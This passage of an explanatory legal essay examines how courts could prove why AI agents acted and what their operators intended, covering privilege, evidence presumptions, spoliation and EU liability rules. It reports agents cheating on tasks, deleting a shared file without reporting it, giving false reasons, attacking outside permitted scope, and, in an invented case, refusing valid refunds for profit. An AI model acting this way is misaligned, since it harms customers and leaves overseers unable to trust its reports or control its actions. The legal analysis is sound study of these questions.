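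Rakoff (2026) ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that neither protection applied. According to O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026), he reasoned that the conversations were not confidential and that Heppner had not held them at his lawyers' direction. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case in Michigan, another federal court protected a self-represented woman's use of ChatGPT. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner AI Privilege 2026* lists among the key factors that she was preparing for litigation and that the court regarded ChatGPT as a tool, not a person.

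The Washington Legal Foundation notes in an April commentary that *Heppner* left open what happens when a lawyer uses the AI, when a client uses it on a lawyer's instructions, or when the system is not public. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning extends to some business services. A hospital manager who asks a chatbot whether the billing was illegal should therefore not assume the exchange is protected.

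*Heppner* and *Warner* concerned people seeking help with their own cases, not an agent's chain of thought. The claim to protection is weaker for the billing agent's transcripts than for the material in either case, because the agent produced them in the ordinary course of business rather than to obtain legal advice. Sending them to a lawyer afterwards would not make the originals privileged.

But work-product protection will often cover replays that the hospital's lawyers commission for the lawsuit, and the federal civil rules largely bar the other side from questioning experts who advise a party but do not testify. The hospital could have one expert try 50 versions in private, then ask another to testify about the version that looked best for the hospital. The testifying expert could truthfully report that she had tried only one. To prevent this, the two sides could agree on the edits and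 the number of runs before anyone starts, or the judge could have the neutral expert run the replays.

### England's presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) bluntly describes this rebuttable presumption as "the computer is always right".

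Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the party offering computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and the Law Gazette notes that the Post Office had wanted the change because prosecutions could fail on technical requirements. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who ran local post offices, of theft, fraud and false accounting. The evidence came from Horizon, accounting software that turned out to be faulty. Mayer Brown (2025) counts only 90 convictions in the preceding 11 years, and the roughly sevenfold rise in the annual rate should have been enough to make somebody suspect the software. Parliament quashed the convictions en masse in May 2024.

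Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the presumption is hard to rebut because the necessary evidence is usually inside the system. According to BCS, the British computing society, the ministry attributes the Horizon convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. Both explanations can be true, because the Post Office withheld evidence the defendants needed and the presumption let it win without producing that evidence.

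Reform has been slow. The ministry's call for evidence closed in April 2025. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption and admitting contested computer evidence only if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. According to Lord Arbuthnot in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), she withdrew the amendment after talks with the minister, who preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules. Ministers had earlier objected that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence. Arbuthnot answered that France, Germany and India have stricter requirements and their criminal courts still function.

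The committee that writes the rules put computer evidence and hearsay on its *1 May 2026 agenda*, but *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made that June, left the part on hearsay unchanged. According to the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026*, the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also a common-law rule, so removing it may require an Act of Parliament.

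For an AI agent, a court would have to decide what "operating correctly" means. It could reasonably presume that a server recorded the billing agent's output accurately, at least until someone produced evidence of a fault. But a model that writes a false reason for its conduct may be working as its developer built it. The presumption is therefore no reason to believe a chain of thought, even when nobody disputes the log that contains it.

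## Moving from the agent's conduct to the people responsible

After a court admits the logs, the chain of thought and the replays, it still has to decide why the agent acted and what a particular person intended, knew or should have known. These two questions are easy to confuse because an agent's stated reason often repeats words that a person typed, but proving that the agent had a motive does not prove that its owner shared it.

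In an invented case, an online shoe shop uses an AI agent to answer refund requests. Its terms promise a refund within 30 days to anyone who can prove the purchase with a receipt or a bank statement. The customer service manager wrote a paragraph in the system prompt telling the agent to maximise profit and require proof of purchase. A customer returns £80 boots with a bank statement, and the agent refuses to refund her. Over the following months, it refuses about 15 per cent of valid claims.

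### Why the agent refused

The agent may have refused in order to save the shop money, or it may have misread the rule about proof as requiring a receipt. Its chain of thought mentions that a refund would reduce profit. Suppose the agent writes something like that in 60 per cent of the refusals it makes to save money and in 10 per cent of those it makes by mistake. The likelihood ratio is then 6. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

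The investigator next deletes the paragraph from the system prompt and replays the claims, and the refusals fall sharply. If she would expect such a fall 80 per cent of the time when profit was the reason and 20 per cent of the time when the agent had misread the rule, the ratio is 4. Starting from even odds, and treating the two findings as independent, she gets

1 × 6 × 4 = 24,

or odds of 24 to 1 that profit was the reason. That is a probability of 96 per cent.

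But the findings may overlap, because the paragraph she deleted also contained the rule about proof. An agent that had misread the rule might well have repeated the word "profit" from the same paragraph, and deleting the paragraph would have removed the source of its mistake. So once she has seen the word in the chain of thought, a fall in refusals is more likely under the innocent explanation than she assumed. If the probability of that fall is 53 per cent rather than 20, the second ratio drops to about 1.5 and the odds to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent.

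She can largely fix this by deleting only the words about profit and running the claims again. Her starting odds matter too. If she had initially thought a misreading was three times as likely as a profit motive, the overlapping evidence would leave her at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent, in favour of a misreading.

Suppose better replays establish beyond doubt that the agent refused refunds to save money. The investigator has still learned nothing about what the manager wanted, because the agent received her instruction but not her reasons for writing it. The same words would have produced refusals at the same rate whether she hoped to cheat customers or just wanted the shop to do well. The agent's motive therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 on the question of her intent. The agent's conduct becomes evidence about her only if she knew of it, for instance from a test or a complaint. California's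 AB 316 would stop the shop from using the agent's autonomy as a defence, but it would not prove what the manager intended.

### What the manager knew and wanted

The investigator should start with the system prompt's edit history. If the words "maximise profit" came from a template that a contractor sells to hundreds of shops, and the manager never read them, the contractor's records of complaints from other shops may matter more than anything the manager wrote. If the manager tried five versions of the prompt and kept the one that made the agent refuse the most claims, the test records are evidence that she wanted the refusals.

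The table shows how different findings would affect the case against her.

| What the investigator finds | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The manager wrote to a colleague that the agent should keep refusing until customers gave up | Purpose |
| She saw weekly figures showing that the agent was refusing about one valid claim in seven, and left it running | Knowledge, or at least recklessness |
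| She read a report that the agent had refused 6 of 40 valid claims in a test, and launched it unchanged | Recklessness |
| Nobody tested the agent or read the complaints | Negligence |
| The agent passed 200 test claims, a clerk checked a sample every week, and the shop stopped the agent and paid customers when the first error appeared | Probably no fault |

A simple calculation can support the negligence claim. If the agent refuses 15 per cent of valid claims, a test with only 20 claims would reveal the problem about 96 per cent of the time. A shop that skipped such a small test would struggle to show that it took reasonable care. If a fault affects only one claim in 200, a test of 200 claims would miss it about 37 per cent of the time, so a careful shop could easily overlook it. Even a shop that took reasonable care would normally still owe the customer her £80, because it promised to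 pay.

If the shop expects 1,000 valid claims a year, a manager who has read the report of six refusals in 40 can be practically certain that the agent will refuse some of them, though not which ones. It is harder to say whether this certainty counts as knowledge. If it does, so might a carmaker's certainty that some of its cars will kill someone, and courts have generally been reluctant to go that far. They might be less reluctant here, because a shop can run a useful service without wrongful refusals. Recklessness would still be easier to prove than knowledge.

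The manager's state of mind can also change while the agent runs. Suppose she launched it untested in March, read a summary of 40 complaints on 1 June and did nothing until August. She may have been only negligent about the refusals in April, but by July she knew what the agent was doing. The investigator should therefore sort the refusals by date before deciding which claims to bring.

If the manager rewrote the prompt in August, after the harm, so that the agent paid valid claims, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would bar claimants from using the repair to prove that she had been negligent. The rule exists so that people are not afraid to fix things. Claimants could still use the repair to show that a fix was possible, if the shop denied it. The rule would not protect a change that made matters worse, such as an instruction to stop telling customers how to complain.

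A failure to supervise an agent can support different conclusions about a manager's state of mind, depending on the reason for it. Suppose a clerk had to approve each of the agent's refusals until the manager abolished that step. She may have been careless if she did it to save the clerk's salary. But if she did it because the clerk kept overruling the agent, she had weekly warnings that its refusals might be wrong, and recklessness or even purpose becomes plausible.

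### Published misconduct rates as a warning

Negligence depends on what a careful business would have foreseen, and published tests can help show that. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave in safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

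A customer could argue that a shop ignored the tracker's public warning when it gave Gemini 3.8 Flash control of refunds without checking the agent's work. She would have to show that the tracker existed before the shop deployed the agent, and that a careful shop would have looked at it. Evidence that the manager had read the tracker would also help to prove recklessness.

The shop could answer that an average across scenarios is weak evidence about one deployment. A model that cheats in every run of one scenario and in none of the other 24 averages 4 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, and Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Neither the score nor the interval measures how often a shoe shop's agent would refuse valid refunds.

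Vaid's experiments support this objection because they show how much the same model's conduct can depend on what it has seen. Agents that had seen the system accept a teammate's cheat later cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, even though the new problem's shared record was empty. Agents that had previously seen only an empty record cheated 32 per cent of the time. An agent that keeps notes of past shortcuts could therefore behave much worse in a shop than in a public test.

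Others argue that cheating on minor tasks is a warning sign of worse conduct when more is at stake, as Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. This gives a shop good reason to be wary of a model with a high score, but the shop cannot work out a refund rate from that score.

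European product law already allows courts to find an item defective because of the group it belongs to. In a 2015 case against Boston Scientific, according to Mondaq, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pacemakers and implanted defibrillators could be defective because they belonged to a group with an abnormally high failure rate, without proof that a particular patient's device was faulty. For an AI agent, the comparable group is probably agents using the same model, prompt and tools, since changing the prompt or tools can change the failure rate. If the contractor's template had produced wrongful refusals in hundreds of shops, that would be strong evidence that it was defective in this one.

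More specific warnings deserve more weight when they match the agent's work. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in simulated security tests, GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks outside its permitted scope more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A company that later ran Astra in a similar test with real internet access could hardly call such an attack unforeseeable, but the finding would have little relevance to a shoe shop. The Vending-Bench episode, in which Claude skipped the $3.50 refund under instructions to maximise its bank balance, is a closer warning for the shop. Gray Swan's separate test of dark patterns (manipulative tactics) may also be relevant. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 30.7 per cent on that test and 18.6 per cent on cheating.

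User reports could also help show that a harm was foreseeable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving, 622 of which describe destructive actions. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't show how often agents misbehave because nobody knows how many runs went well. But foreseeability doesn't require a precise rate, and many similar reports could show that a careful company should have expected the problem.

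Published rates can also be too low. The AI monitor that UK AISI uses to find cheating may miss some of it, so the institute treats its results as lower bounds. A model's good score therefore doesn't justify a shop skipping its own tests. Published rates are most useful for showing that a careful shop would have tested its agent. The results of those tests would be much better evidence of what the shop should have foreseen.

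### When the records are missing

Some cases remain ambiguous even with complete records. The burden of proof then decides them, so a civil court that considers negligence and bad luck equally likely must reject a negligence claim. Without adjustment, this rule would be unfair if the case is ambiguous because the defendant destroyed the evidence.

When a party loses evidence, a court can draw an adverse inference, which means concluding that the evidence would have hurt that party. In American federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs when courts can do this for electronic records. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in *Judicature*, explains that the rule applies only if a party had a duty to preserve the information, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and nobody can restore or replace it. A judge may then order measures to cure any harm to the other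 side, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. But the judge can tell jurors to presume that the information was unfavourable only after a finding that the party *intended* to deprive its opponent of it.

Logikcull's *For mere 'irresponsible behavior,' court reaches for Rule 37's heavy artillery* quotes the drafters' reasoning that even gross negligence "does not logically support" the inference that lost evidence was unfavourable. That is usually right, since careless people lose helpful records too. However, it means that a claimant who lacks proof that the manager intended to cheat customers must now prove that somebody intended to destroy the records. Some courts have inferred that intent from how badly a company behaved. In *O'Berry*, a road accident case, the court inferred it from the company's irresponsible handling of a driver's log.

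If an agent overwrites its own memory file during the lawsuit, there may be no person who intended the loss, so the customer would probably get only the milder measures. A shop also cannot avoid responsibility just because another company stores its transcripts. According to the *Judicature* article, a contractual right to obtain records from a third party can give enough control over them for a court to impose sanctions.

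A replay produces a new text and can show only what the agent tends to do, so it does not replace a deleted chain of thought, even if the shop argues that it does. Payment records, however, could fully replace a lost list of refused refunds.

The value of an adverse inference depends on which records are missing. If the shop deliberately deleted the transcripts, a jury could infer that they showed the agent refusing refunds for profit. That inference alone would not show what the manager wanted, because the transcripts might never have revealed it. But if she deleted them herself the day after a customer threatened to sue, the deletion suggests that she knew or suspected what they contained.

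### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not anyone's intention or negligence. The directive replaces the EU's old product liability law and covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help a customer facing thousands of pages of logs.

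Under Article 10, if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective, whether or not anyone meant to hide something. The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

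The legislators eased the burden of proof on the grounds that manufacturers "have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person", as quoted by the National Law Review. This reasoning applies especially to AI agents, because the developer may hold the only readable chain of thought and the only copy of the model.

But the directive would not help the customer with the boots, because it does not cover purely financial losses such as a refused refund. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless the property is used only for professional purposes, and the loss of data that is not used for professional purposes. It would therefore not cover the inflated hospital bills or the deletion of PocketOS's live database, though it could cover the loss of someone's family photos if an agent wiped them.

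The duty to disclose is also limited to evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a developer that never stored a chain of thought has none to disclose. The claimant might still benefit from the presumption for excessively difficult cases, but she would need other evidence that a defect was likely.

### The directive the EU withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the proposal, describes two main provisions. One would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. The other, a rebuttable presumption of causality, would have made it easier to link a defendant's fault to the damage.

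The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) records the formal notice of withdrawal on 6 October 2025. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on each country's law, as Baker McKenzie notes.

Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) argues that victims lose more from the withdrawal than businesses do, partly because national law can cover financial losses that product liability excludes. For the customer with the boots, however, the difference is probably small. A refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the directive's disclosure provision would not have helped her. For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption of causality would have applied only where causation was excessively difficult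 to prove. Even then, she would have had to prove that the shop was at fault, for instance through the manager's carelessness, before a court could presume that this fault led to the agent's refusal.

### Liability without fault

In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. Strict liability makes sense when the operator profits from the risk and can insure against it. Verfassungsblog objects that applying it to every user, including people with no expertise, may be disproportionate.

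American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful, the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Claimants would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. In the same article, Anat Lior says courts can sometimes infer fault without examining the system's internal workings, as when an autonomous car runs a red light. Similarly, if a shop's agent refuses one valid claim in seven, a judge could see that something went badly wrong without reading the agent's chain of thought.

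Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that existing tort law can handle most of these cases with targeted changes. He compares uncertainty about causation to the uncertainty courts already deal with in medical malpractice, when a patient might not have recovered even with proper treatment. He also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In American law, the claimant would then generally not have to show that a better design existed, but she would still have to connect the data to the harm.

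### Incentives to keep or avoid records

Any rule that relies on logs also affects whether companies keep them. Suppose customers sue the shop for £100,000. With full logs, they would win 70 per cent of the time if the shop had been careless and 5 per cent of the time if it had been careful. Without logs, they would win 30 per cent of the time in either case.

The companies whose logs a court most needs have the strongest reason not to keep them. Keeping logs reduces a careful shop's expected payment from £30,000 to £5,000, but a careless shop saves £40,000 by having none. A shop that does not know which it is can expect to save money by not logging if it thinks there is more than about a 38 per cent chance that it has been careless.

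Suppose courts presume against a company with no logs, so that claimants win 80 per cent of those cases. The careless shop expects to pay £80,000 without logs and £70,000 with them, so it keeps them. If the presumption raised the claimants' success rate only to 60 per cent, the shop would still expect to pay less without logs. The presumption therefore changes a careless company's behaviour only if claimants win more often when logs are missing than when the logs are damaging.

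Rule 37(e) creates no new duty to keep records, and it does not apply to information lost before a duty to preserve begins, which is usually when a lawsuit becomes reasonably foreseeable. A shop that deletes transcripts every night may therefore face no penalty for those it deleted before the first serious complaint. A written demand to preserve records can change that by making litigation foreseeable. According to Axios, more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident. A customer can send the shop a similar letter, although by then her own transcript may be gone.

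The EU directive gives companies a stronger incentive to hand over existing logs than to create logs in the first place. Its presumptions also give careful companies a reason to keep records, which they may need to rebut a claim. Claimants generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, so a developer that deletes everything after 30 days may lose evidence it needs to defend itself. The AI Act's logging duties help only for the high-risk systems they cover.

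Negligence law could partly make up for the lack of a recorded intention if courts treated logging and review as part of reasonable care. A company would then risk liability for having no records as well as for having damaging ones. Claimants would still have to show that reviewing the logs would have prevented the harm. That should be fairly easy when an agent's refusals continued for months, but hard when the harm came from a single sudden act.

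Legislatures could provide a clearer solution by requiring companies to keep transcripts for a minimum period when their agents make decisions about customers' money. If a company had no transcript from that period, a court would presume the agent had acted wrongly unless other records showed otherwise. The presumption should not extend to the manager's intent, because the missing transcript might have revealed nothing about it, and she may only have been bad at keeping records.
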